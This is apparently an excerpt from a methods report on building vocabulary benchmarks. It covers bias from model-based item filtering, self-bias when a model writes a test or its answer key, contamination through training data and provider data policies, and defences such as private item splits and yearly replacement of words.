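When a set is too easy, researchers often drop the items that a chosen model answers correctly. This makes the set harder, but not equally hard for every model.

Suppose three models each know 700 of the 1,000 words on a list. The second model shares 600 of its known words with the first, and the third, a close relative of the first, shares 660. If the researchers drop the 700 words that the first model knows, that model will score 0% on the remaining 300. The second will score 33%, because it knows 100 of them, and the third will score 13%, because it knows only 40.

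Such a filter also raises the share of faulty items. If 50 of 1,000 items have wrong keys and the filter model gets 80% of the sound items right, 190 sound items and all 50 faulty ones will remain, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. If the model gets 95% of the sound items right, about half the remaining items will be faulty. The answer key should therefore be checked before filtering, and an expert should reread the items that remain.

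Using a panel of models reduces the disadvantage for each member but doesn't remove it. Suppose an item is kept if fewer than half the panel solves it. One model's vote matters only when the other votes don't already decide the outcome, and the item is then kept if the model fails it and dropped if the model solves it. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that if the answers used for the filter also count towards a model's score, the model can't gain from its own vote compared with giving its seat to an outside model.

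Li measured the loss by applying such rules to stored results. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, a panel member lost 4.07 points when the panel had eight models and 0.39 when it had 96. Members of a panel of eight still lost 1.24 points when they answered the same tasks in a different prompt format. When half the panel came from one line of models, models from that line that had not voted lost about 0.66 points compared with a more mixed panel.

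MMLU-Pro shows the effect in a published benchmark. Its makers dropped questions from an older test, MMLU, if more than half of eight models answered them correctly. Four of the eight were Llama 2 models. Li compared models' scores on the surviving questions with their scores on the full test. Five of the filter models scored an average of 1.68 points lower on the surviving questions than other models of similar overall accuracy. Llama-2-13b scored 5.36 points lower, while Yi-6B scored about one point higher. Later human review also removed questions, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

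When Li added models derived from the filter models, 36 pairs clearly reversed order, and the model that fell behind in each pair was always derived from Llama 2. Among the 35 filter and unrelated models that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, about as many as in a random selection. The filter also left 31 weaker models at 24% to 27%, about what guessing would give, so their scores on the surviving questions no longer distinguished them.

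A filter based on one model may also fail to remove the fault it targets. Ovcharov dropped the judges' exam questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. When models saw only the options for the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. The filter tended to lower scores more for models whose guesses resembled Haiku's.

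The filter also affected results when models did see the questions. In a sample, Haiku answered 80.5% of the dropped questions correctly but 57.5% of those that remained. GPT-5.6, the stronger model, scored 96% on both. A benchmark maker who looked only at Haiku would think the set had become much harder, but it was no harder for GPT-5.6.

Building items to mislead models may also make results less stable. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) reports that HellaSwag, a test whose wrong answer choices were designed to fool weak models, had about three times as much unexplained noise per item as MMLU. The finding comes from one family of small models, so it may not hold for current models.

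Choosing rarer words by an outside measure such as Zipf frequency is a safer way to make a word list harder. If that isn't enough, researchers can use one group of models to select items and score a different group. One procedure in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) takes this approach, using only results from a separate set of models to drop items that are too easy or do little to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The models in one group should not be closely related to those in the other, because filtering can also affect models that weren't used for it.

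Li recommends publishing the members of the filter panel, the exact rule, how it treats ties and each model's result on every item. Scores for panel members and related models should appear separately from the rest. Publishing scores on the unfiltered list as well would let readers see how much the filter affects a model's ranking.

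## Testing whether the set favours the model that built it

A set can pass all the checks described so far and still favour the model that built it. A high score on its own set doesn't prove favouritism, because the model may be good or the set easy. Similarly, *Play Favorites* (2025) notes that a model that grades answers may be right to give its own the best marks if the other answers are worse. A measure of self-bias therefore has to allow for both the model's ability and the difficulty of the set.

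### Measuring self-bias

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, compared each model with a panel of models, first on the set it had written and then on a human-made set:

$$R(M \mid S) = \frac{\text{score of model } M \text{ on set } S}{\text{average score of the panel on set } S}$$

$$\text{self-bias}(M) = R(M \mid \text{own set}) - R(M \mid \text{human-made set})$$

Suppose a model scores 0.90 on its own set, where the panel averages 0.75. Its relative score is 0.90/0.75 = 1.20. On a human-made set, the model scores 0.81 and the panel averages 0.75, so its relative score is 1.08. The self-bias is 1.20 − 1.08 = 0.12, which here corresponds to a difference of nine percentage points in the model's raw score.

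Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write questions in mathematics and language understanding. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the panel average were 75%, those figures would amount to about eight and four percentage points.

The true values could be somewhat higher because the seven builders also formed the panel, so each builder's inflated score raised the average it was compared with. If the panel in the example consisted of the model itself and six others averaging 0.75, the formula would give 0.10 instead of 0.12.

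If a model's training data included questions from the human-made set, its score on that set will be too high and its self-bias will look too small, or even negative. A statistical test flagged two of the seven models for this on the mathematics set and four on the language set.

The formula is also unreliable when the sets differ greatly in difficulty. A strong model that scores 60% on a hard human-made set, where the panel averages 40%, has a relative score of 1.50. On an easy set with a panel average of 90%, even a perfect score gives only 1.11. The self-bias would be −0.39 or lower, even if the easy set favoured the model.

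One test compares a model's results on the set it built with its results on sets built by other models. The comparison needs no human-made set, so contamination of such a set does not matter, but an advantage can still go undetected if the sets are very easy.

### Where the advantage comes from

Yuan and colleagues separated three possible causes by letting the builder control only one part of the set at a time.

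| Cause | What the builder supplied | Effect in mathematics | Effect in language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subject | Questions, which another model reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | New wording for human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong answers account for 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The effects add up to more than the total self-bias (0.137 compared with 0.103 in mathematics), so they probably overlap. The test of subject choice used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human annotators. Any mistakes it shared with a builder would have counted as correct answers, so the figure for subject choice is less certain.

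Errors in an answer key favour the model that wrote it, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. If a model writes the key for 200 words and gets 20 wrong, it can repeat those mistakes and outscore a rival that knows just as many of the other 180.

| | Builder | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 180 words with a sound key | 160 | 160 |
| Repeats the key's mistake on the other 20 | 16 | 4 |
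| Knows the real meaning of the other 20 | 2 | 14 |
| Score with the faulty key | 88% | 82% |
| Score with a corrected key | 81% | 87% |

The faulty key reverses the ranking of the two models. The rival also gains a little from the mistakes it shares with the builder, so a model closely related to the builder would probably gain more. The share of broken items also depends on the builder, and in BenchBench it ranged from 3.5% to 14.1%.

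Yuan and colleagues also prove that, averaged over a group of models, a model agrees with its own key at least as often as with a key from the group. Suppose one model defines "enervate" as "weaken" 90% of the time and as "energise" 10% of the time, while a second model gives those answers 30% and 70% of the time. Two separate answers from the same model will match 82% of the time for the first model and 58% for the second, an average of 70%. Answers from different models will match only 34% of the time. Because the proof concerns only agreement, it applies even to questions that have no right answer.

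The choice of items may matter more for word lists than for questions, because a model can hardly propose a word it has never learned, whereas it can write a mathematics problem it can't solve. Suppose two models each know 800 of 1,000 suitable words, with 680 words in common. If the first model proposes the 800 words it knows, it will score 100% on the list and the second will score 85%, even though they know the same number of words. The real effect is likely to be smaller, because models can produce words they can't define, as Singh and colleagues found with compressed models.

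### Writing the test and scoring it

Some benchmarks have no answer key, and a model scores free-form answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this kind of scoring in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language pair. All three then translated every text, and the model that had written it scored the translations. The researchers converted the scores into ranks, where 1 is best. The table shows averages for translations from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English.

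| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on the benchmark it built, and Claude came last on the other two. Kurdish was the only exception among the individual languages, where Gemini ranked no higher on its own benchmark than on the others.

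Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the gap between a model's rank in its own benchmark and its average rank in the other models' benchmarks. For Claude, that is 1.67 − 1.12, or 0.55 of a place. To separate the effect of writing the texts from the effect of scoring the translations, they had an independent program score translations of the models' texts, and had the models score translations of human-written texts.

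| The model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts only | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Scored the translations only | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Did both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The researchers conclude that the two effects reinforce each other. Writing and scoring together produced more bias than writing alone for all three models, but more than scoring alone only for Claude. The comparison with scoring alone is inexact because the human-written texts were different. The first row is the most relevant to a word list with a fixed key, and its effects are the smallest.

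Part of the writing effect may come from models avoiding what they can't do. When a model had to supply a reference translation with each text, translation quality improved, most of all for Gemini. The texts may have become easier for all the models, though, not just the one that wrote them. A model that has to propose a word and its definition together might similarly avoid words it can't define. Asking for the words first could help, but self-bias remained in the translation study when models wrote the texts without reference translations.

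The models also wrote repetitive texts in languages they handled less well. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba repeated the same phrases many times, and in one example Gemini turned such a text into a normal English paragraph. Such repetition is unlikely to affect a list of single words, but in a language that models write poorly, a proposer might invent words and then define them consistently. This is another reason to check every candidate in a dictionary.

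When the models wrote texts in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, no model's self-bias exceeded 0.15 of a place, and some values were negative. On open-ended questions in English, Gemini and Claude also showed almost no self-bias, but GPT-4.1 ranked itself 0.21 places higher than the others ranked it, about the same as in Bemba. An English list is therefore probably safer than one in a language with little training text, but it still carries some risk.

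Only three models built benchmarks, and the study uses the other builders' rankings in place of true quality, so a bias shared by two builders could make the third look biased. The benchmarks were more reliable for comparing models that had not built them. All three builders' benchmarks ranked the open models Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 in the same order.

### A ranking that changed with the builder

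Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *RankJudge* that newer models can show the effect too. Their benchmark tests how well models judge conversations. Each item pairs two conversations about the same source material, one with a flaw planted in a single turn, such as an evasive answer. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the published pairs. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set from the same instructions and tested the same 21 judges on it.

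| Judge | Rank when GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs | Rank when Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |

The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979. With the two builders included, the correlation was still 0.917, although one had moved five places and the other eight. A high correlation between two rankings therefore doesn't rule out a large advantage for a builder.

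Some of the movement could be due to chance, since the second set had only 107 usable pairs, compared with 652 in the first. In the original ranking, fewer than 100 rating points separated third place from ninth, with margins of error of about 50 points, so GPT-5.5 could fall several places without a large change in its results. Opus 4.7 had been more than 200 points behind third place, so its rise is harder to explain by chance.

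The experiment can't show where either builder would rank on a neutral set. GPT-5.5 may be too high in the first ranking and too low in the second, where the pairs came from a competitor. Pairs from a third company's model would give a better estimate of both builders' ranks.

### Studies that found no advantage

*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) found no clear sign of self-bias in a test of code completion. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote about 600 of the test's 1,800 tasks, and two people reviewed every task. The nine models tested included newer ones from the companies that made these three.

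The researchers tested whether models were more likely to solve tasks by a builder from their own company. They controlled for each model's overall ability, the builder, the programming language, the type of task and the length of the answer. The effect was small and not statistically significant. Model rankings on the three builders' tasks also correlated at 0.91 or higher.

One of the nine models could move about two places in the ranking and the correlation could still be 0.91, so the estimate that adjusted for ability and difficulty is the stronger evidence. But a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a modest advantage.

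GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B each wrote a third of the 24,750 invented patient cases in *MENTALBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for psychiatric diagnosis. The paper tested these models on one another's cases.

| Tested model | GPT's cases | Gemini's cases | Qwen's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.5% | 36.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.2% | 43.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.6% | 59.7% | 58.1% |

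All three models, including Gemini, did best on Gemini's cases, so those cases were probably slightly easier. To correct for this, we can compare the average of the three results on models' own cases with the average of the other six. Each model and each set of cases has equal weight in both averages, so differences in ability and difficulty cancel out. The averages are 45.8% for own cases and 46.1% for the rest. With 8,250 cases per builder, an average advantage of more than about one percentage point would probably have been visible.

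*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) reached a similar result by changing only the wording. Kimi 2.5 Thinking wrote the original patient records, and GPT 5.3 then produced another version with the same facts and correct answers. The ranking of models hardly changed, and GPT did worse on its own version.

Other null results are weaker evidence. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compares the scores of a company's models with those of all other models on a set written by one of that company's models. The differences were close to zero for GPT and Gemini and two points for Claude. But the comparison doesn't adjust for the models' overall ability, so a weak model could have an advantage on its own set and still score no better than the rest. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) also found no same-company effect, but it measured how often models gave biased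 answers, not how often they answered correctly.

An average can also hide large differences between models. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of how models use software tools, models averaged only 0.5 points higher on tasks by builders from their own company. But GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its company's tasks and 46.4% of the others. Without its company's tasks, it fell from a clear second place to roughly level with the third-place model. Another model scored 19 points lower on its own company's tasks than on the others. Some of these gaps may reflect differences in task difficulty, because the comparison doesn't correct for how other models did on the same tasks.

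### Why the results differ

| Study | Source of the correct answers | Scoring | Were the builders tested? | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The builder | Match with the key | Yes | Clear |
| Xu and colleagues | No key | The builder or a separate program | Yes | Clear, smaller with the program |
| Tang and colleagues | The builder, which planted the flaws | Match with the key | Yes | Large |
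| Kumarappan and colleagues | The builder, with human review | Running the code | No, only newer relatives | None found |
| *MENTALBENCH* | Rules that a psychiatrist checked | Match with the key | Yes | None found |

How much a set favours the model that built it seems to depend largely on where the answers come from. In MentalBench, the builders only turned prepared facts into patient stories, so they could not put their own mistakes into the answer key. In RankJudge, the builder's idea of an evasive answer determined what counted as one. This fits the finding by Yuan and colleagues that wrong answers are the largest cause of the bias, and the small effect of rewording in *Synthetic Hospital*.

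A vocabulary test's answer key can also favour the wording of the model that wrote it, even if every listed answer is right. A coding test, by comparison, accepts any program that works, however it is written.

The distance between builders and tested models may also have helped DevBench avoid this bias. GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 come from the same company, but the newer model probably avoids many of the older one's mistakes. More closely related models can share an advantage. In *CSWBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded creative writing and favoured two other GPT models about as much as itself. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found a similar pattern when it re-examined an earlier experiment in which models answered questions using model-written texts. Both studies concern preferences for text rather than knowledge of words, but they suggest that leaving out only the builder isn't enough.

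These studies don't establish which difference mattered most, because they also used different tasks and models. In the translation results, writing the texts had an effect even when an independent program did the scoring, so a fixed, correct answer key would not remove every advantage.

### What reduces self-bias

Yuan and colleagues combined four remedies:

1. Each builder sees the topics proposed by all the builders and draws up a broader list from them.
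2. The builders reword one another's questions.
3. Each builder sees the other models' answers to its questions and corrects its key.
4. The researchers mix questions from several builders, taking more from those whose results agree with the mixture as a whole.

The next table shows the average self-bias as they added these remedies.

| Set | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
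| One builder | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| With the first three remedies | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| Plus an equal mix of builders | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| With a weighted mix instead | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The full method raised the average correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-made sets from 0.655 to 0.833 across these three subjects and two ways of generating questions. It needed about 30% more text from the models, which raises the cost accordingly.

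Most of the reduction came from mixing the builders equally. The self-bias was 0.031 with three builders and 0.008 with seven, roughly what one would expect if each builder kept its advantage but had written only a third or a seventh of the questions.

Mixing words from several models therefore spreads the advantage among them instead of removing it. Suppose every model gains nine points on words it proposed. If three models each supply a third of the list, they gain nothing over one another, but each gains three points overall over a model that supplied no words.

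Adding questions to the set makes scores more precise, but it doesn't remove the builder's advantage either. When Yuan and colleagues increased the number of questions per topic from 50 to 200, self-bias in the equal mix stayed at 0.021.

The weighted mix starts with equal shares. It then compares the models' scores on each builder's questions with their scores on the whole mixture, gives more weight to builders whose results correlate better, and repeats this until the weights settle. With three builders, self-bias fell only from 0.031 to 0.030. The method could also give too little weight to the best builder if the others shared a mistake. For a small project, equal shares are simpler and probably almost as good.

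Although wrong answers were the main cause of self-bias, trying to correct them reduced it slightly less in mathematics than rewording did. Most of the errors in the mathematics sets remained, with the share of correct answers rising only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini. For a word list, checking the key against dictionaries should work better than asking the same models to reconsider, because a dictionary is less likely to share their mistakes.

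Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the writing effect by choosing more varied texts. They measured each text's overlap with the five most similar texts from the same builder and kept the 50 texts out of 200 with the least overlap. An independent program scored the translations.

| Texts kept | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Random | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
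| Most varied | 0.17 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

Compared with a random choice, the filter reduced self-bias by 0.04 to 0.10 of a place. When the models that built the sets also scored the translations, the filter still reduced Gemini's self-bias but made almost no difference for GPT-4.1 or Claude. The method compares strings of letters, so it would not be very meaningful for single words. A list maker could instead choose words from many subjects and frequency ranges, though nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces self-bias.

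### A test for a word list

No published study appears to have measured self-bias in a word list. Singh and colleagues used only one model to propose words, so they could not compare its words with another model's. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) has 2,406 English and Chinese definitions, each meant to lead to a particular word, and used Qwen2.5-72B to choose which other answers to accept. Llama 3.1-70B's judgments of whether a definition had only one answer matched Qwen's in 90% of a sample of 400. That is a useful check on the answer key, but it doesn't show whether Qwen models score higher because a Qwen model helped to write the key.

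A project could measure self-bias as follows:

1. At least four models from different companies each propose a list, with the same rules, prompt and number of words.
2. The project applies the same dictionary checks and expert review to every list and writes all the answer keys from the same outside source.
3. Every proposer takes the test on every list, along with several models from other companies that proposed nothing.
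4. The project compares each proposer's results on its own list with its results on the others, and corrects for how hard the lists were for the outside models.

The scores in the next table are invented. The last row is the average of the outside models.

| Tested model | List A | List B | List C | List D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 76% | 82% | 82% |
| B | 76% | 76% | 78% | 78% |
| C | 70% | 66% | 78% | 72% |
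| D | 66% | 62% | 68% | 70% |
| Outside models | 74% | 70% | 76% | 76% |

Model B has a 4-point advantage on its own list, even though it scores 76% there and averages 77.3% on the others. The outside models score 5.3 points lower on list B than on the other lists, which suggests that list B is harder, but model B scores only 1.3 points lower. Its advantage is the difference, 5.3 − 1.3. The same calculation gives 8 points for A, 6 for C and 2 for D, so the average across the four models is 5 points.

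The lists will probably share many common words. A shared word can't favour one of the models that proposed it over another, so if half of every list were shared, an advantage on the remaining words would look only half as large across the whole list. Calculating the advantage separately for words that only one model proposed would show its full size, although these words may also be rarer and harder.

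To check whether chance could explain the result, the project can shuffle which list counts as each model's own. With four proposers there are 24 possible arrangements, including the true one. If the true arrangement gives the largest average advantage, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 24, or about 4%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* notes that this is the lowest probability possible with four models. With three proposers, the probability can't be lower than 1 in 6, however large the advantage is, so four is the practical minimum and five is better.

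The lists also need to be long enough to measure the advantage precisely. With 100 words per list, the margin of error would be roughly 10 points either way for one model's advantage and about 5 points for the average of four models. Using four times as many words would halve both margins. A small pilot can therefore detect a large advantage but can't rule out one of the size that Yuan and colleagues measured.

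The answer key needs its own test if a model helped to write it. The project can keep the words and the tested models' answers unchanged, have each builder write a separate key, and score all the answers with every key. If a model's own key raises its score more than it raises other models' scores, the key favours that model. The test takes little extra work because it requires no new answers.

*PolicyLLM* (2026) uses three versions of a question set: one with questions from all three builders, one with questions from a single builder, and one that leaves out a builder. Results for a word list could be reported in a similar way, with a main table of scores on all the words, followed by a ranking for each builder that excludes that builder's words. Every model in such a ranking should be tested on the same reduced list. If each model skipped only its own words, model B in the example would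 gain because its list is the hardest.

Each of these rankings should also leave out words proposed by models closely related to the builder. If the builder keeps its place without all these words, the list probably gives it little advantage. If it drops several places, the ranking without them is the fairer one to use for that model, and the published scores should include a note explaining this.

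## Keeping the list out of training data and recording how it was made

A list that is fair on the day of publication can become unreliable later, because newer models may learn its items and answers in training. Contamination can also start earlier, while the list is still a draft. There are four main routes:

| Route | How it would show |
|---|---|
| The proposer recites a published list | The candidates share that list's order, odd entries or mistakes |
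| A commercial service keeps the draft and the answer key | The provider's later models do better than expected, even before publication |
| The published list enters later training data | Newer models gain more on the published words than on words the project kept private |
| One model writes both the test and a tested model's training data | Models trained on the builder's text do better than others of similar ability |

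Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A provider's newest model may simply be better than people expected, so a project needs something to compare it with.

### Why answers matter more than words

Every current model's training data contains the word "dirge", probably along with several dictionary definitions. Models learn vocabulary this way, so this exposure doesn't invalidate a vocabulary test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets a model reach its score without the ability the test should measure. This would be the case if a model had only memorised that option C is the answer for "allay", rather than learning from novels and dictionaries that the word means "relieve".

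A leaked answer helps a model most when the model couldn't work it out any other way. Invented words are an extreme case. If a project publishes "mensible" on a list of invented words, that list may be the only place the word appears in a model's training data, and it also gives the label. Tests of invented words therefore probably need new items more often than tests of real words. Lists of terms to count have no answers to memorise, but *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) warns that models may answer public bias tests with memorised "safe" responses and so look fairer than they are.

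In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much models gain from memorising pairings. The study has 2,048 groups of small programming tasks with four options each. The right option depends on a secret pairing of a code with a value, which a model can't work out through skill. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on the pairings for half of the tasks and the other on the rest, so that every task had one version that had seen its pairing and one that hadn't.

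The versions without the pairing scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Those with it scored 28% to 36%, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. On a 200-word list, that would be 6 to 21 extra correct answers. Rewording the tasks barely changed the gain (3.2 to 10.3 points), but it shrank to 2.8 to 5.6 points when the database layout or programming interface changed. Each pairing appeared 64 times in training, but Singh applied what the models had learned at less than half strength, so a real leak could have a larger or smaller effect.

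It is harder to tell memory from understanding when the labels are ordinary. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* tested 21 models by giving them the name of a questionnaire and an item's number, then asking for the item's wording. The answers had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real items, while a general description of the trait scored 0.32. Most models therefore recited the items no better than someone who knew only the topic, though GPT-5 reached 0.56. When given an item with its key word hidden, the models supplied the word 39% of the time on average.

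The models were far better at identifying which trait an item measures, with an average F1 of 0.94. But an item about being "reserved" obviously concerns extraversion, so a model could classify it even if the questionnaire was not in its training data. High accuracy on the labels of a public word list is equally weak evidence of a leak. As with word norms, a better test would use new words labelled by the same experts.

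### Leaks before publication

If a proposer recites an existing list, the new list will repeat that list's mistakes, and the tested models may have already seen the words and labels. Shared mistakes such as "mentleman" would be strong evidence of recitation, though an overlap like the one between GPT-4.1's words and the published gender list doesn't prove it. To test for recitation, a project can also show a model the first ten words of a published list and ask for the next ten, which works best if the list isn't alphabetical.

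If the model fails to continue the list, that is only weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the list. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, point out that some providers block output that closely matches the training data. Training on leaked items can also raise a model's score on items it can't recite.

Balloccu and colleagues mainly studied leaks through commercial services. They examined research that evaluated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between late 2022 and October 2023. Of 212 relevant papers, 90 used the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. These papers exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets, in some cases with the correct answers. Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that anyone had opted out of this training.

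The total is the amount of data OpenAI could have used for training. Nobody outside the company knows how much it did use. The total may be too high, because the researchers who calculated it assumed a whole dataset was entered whenever a paper didn't mention using a sample. Much of this exposure was easy to avoid. OpenAI stopped training on data sent through its API, the interface for programs, in March 2023, but some researchers kept using the website until September.

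The terms still depend on the product and often on whether the customer pays. The next table draws on pages from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. The row on paid Gemini use follows the 2024 version of Google's terms.

| Service | Does the provider train on the data? | Storage or review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Logs for up to 30 days by default; uploaded files and batches until the customer deletes them |
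| Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user allows it, or for safety models if a chat is flagged | Five years if the user allows training |
| Gemini API, unpaid | Yes | Human reviewers may read it |
| Gemini API, paid | No | Temporary storage |

A project that collects slurs should pay close attention to the rule on flagged chats, because its requests may trigger a safety review. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that API customers can opt in to sharing data by giving feedback in the Playground, OpenAI's testing page, which a project could do by mistake. A model that runs on the project's own computers is the safest choice for a draft and its key. Otherwise, a paid API with training switched off is much better than a free chat window, though the project still has to trust the provider to follow its terms.

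### When one model writes the test and the training data

Developers often train small models on text from larger ones. If the larger model also builds or grades a test, the small model may have an advantage even if it has never seen any of the test's items. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the grading case in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model, a "student", on each set of answers. The large models then judged which of two students had answered a test question better.

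For two students and their two teachers, the preference leakage score is:

$$PLS = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_1-A_1}{A_1}+\frac{W_2-A_2}{A_2}\right)$$

Here $W_1$ is the share of comparisons that the first student wins when its own teacher judges, and $A_1$ is its average share under the two teachers. $W_2$ and $A_2$ are the corresponding shares for the second student. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher and 40% with the other, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%.

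The next table shows how the score changed with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data. The student was Mistral-7B, and the comparison was between GPT and Gemini models.

| Relationship | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Training data from a model derived from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same company and series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

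The effect also depended on which teachers the researchers compared. It was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 for both small models tested. The effect grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no safe threshold. Students that learned only from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers scored 5.2%. Putting a few examples in the prompt did not produce the effect.

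A word list with a fixed key needs no judge, and Li and colleagues found the least bias on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how large the effect would be on a vocabulary test. But a student model may have learned which rare words its teacher tends to use and how it usually defines them. If the teacher then proposes the words or writes the key, both could raise the student's score. Nobody seems to have measured this for word lists.

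Developers rarely say which models generated their training data, so a project often can't exclude models trained on the list builder's output. It can ask the developers and include models with published training data in the comparison. Basing the answer key on a dictionary would also remove one of the two advantages that models trained on the builder's output might have.

### Private words, markers and overlap searches

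A public list can enter training data in many ways. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), training data can include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials based on it. Developers may also train on sets of similar questions, or deliberately add the test items to raise their models' scores. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that other websites quickly copy new benchmarks, and even restricted ones can reach a model indirectly, for example through another model's output.

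A project can check for leaks by keeping part of the list private and comparing a model's scores on the private and public parts. The split has to be random so that both parts are about equally hard. Suppose a project publishes 800 of its 1,000 words and keeps 200 private. For a model that knows about 80% of the words, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about six points between the two parts. The comparison would probably reveal a leak as large as the biggest in LeakScale but miss one that raised the public score by three or four points. Dividing the list in half would only reduce the gap that chance could produce to about five points.

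Models trained before publication help correct for any difference in difficulty between the public and private words. If they score two points higher on the private words and a newer model scores the same on both, the newer model may have gained about two points from the public list.

Researchers can also use a private set to check results from public benchmarks. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) describes four such sets. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the items, and Mistral Large labelled them without seeing the intended answers. If its label differed from the intended answer, whichever of the other two models hadn't written the item labelled it too, and the majority decided. The researchers used a service setting that denied data collection, and they didn't build the sets with models from OpenAI, Qwen or Liquid because the tested systems relied on them. They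 also decided beforehand to describe a negative result as "no distortion large enough to detect at this size", which is a weaker claim than "no leakage".

Every test of a commercial model sends the private words to the provider, so the provider's data terms matter as much during testing as during drafting. Angulo and colleagues argue that holding items back prevents only one of five kinds of contamination, the direct leak of the items. It doesn't help if the model's training data included the sources behind the items, an outcome the model was supposed to predict, or many items of the same type, or if the model can find the answers during the test. In a vocabulary test, a model with web search could look the words up in a dictionary, so the project has to switch search off.

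A marker string is a long random code that the project puts in its files. To avoid contamination, a developer can search the training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers cooperate. It also fails when someone copies the words into a blog post without the code, which is easy to do with a word list. Putting the code next to every item as well as at the top of the file would protect some partial copies.

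Overlap searches look for test items in the training data. For a word list, it makes more sense to search for documents that contain many of the list's words in the same order, or for unusual wording from the answer key. A search for single words is useless because nearly every real word will turn up, and a search for a word together with its correct synonym will mostly find dictionaries. Overlap searches need access to the training data and miss reworded items. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level on those tests.

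### New words every year

Another defence is to replace the words regularly. Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024) built *NewTerm*, an early benchmark of this kind, from the update pages of the Cambridge, Collins and Oxford dictionaries. They collected about 4,200 additions for 2022 and 2,900 for 2023, and chose 300 from each year. A third were new words, such as "Ziziphian" (unable to see the good in others), a third were new phrases, such as "tall relative" (an influential patron), and the rest were old words with new meanings.

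To find terms that a model couldn't easily work out, the researchers had GPT-4 guess each meaning from the spelling and preferred terms where the guess was far from the definition. GPT-4 then wrote three kinds of question: choosing a cause or effect, filling a gap, and judging whether a sentence was plausible. To write the wrong options, it listed related terms and wrote answers that would fit them. It then answered its own questions with the definition in view, and the researchers removed the questions it got wrong. Human annotators agreed with the automatic answer in 82.4% of cases for 2022.

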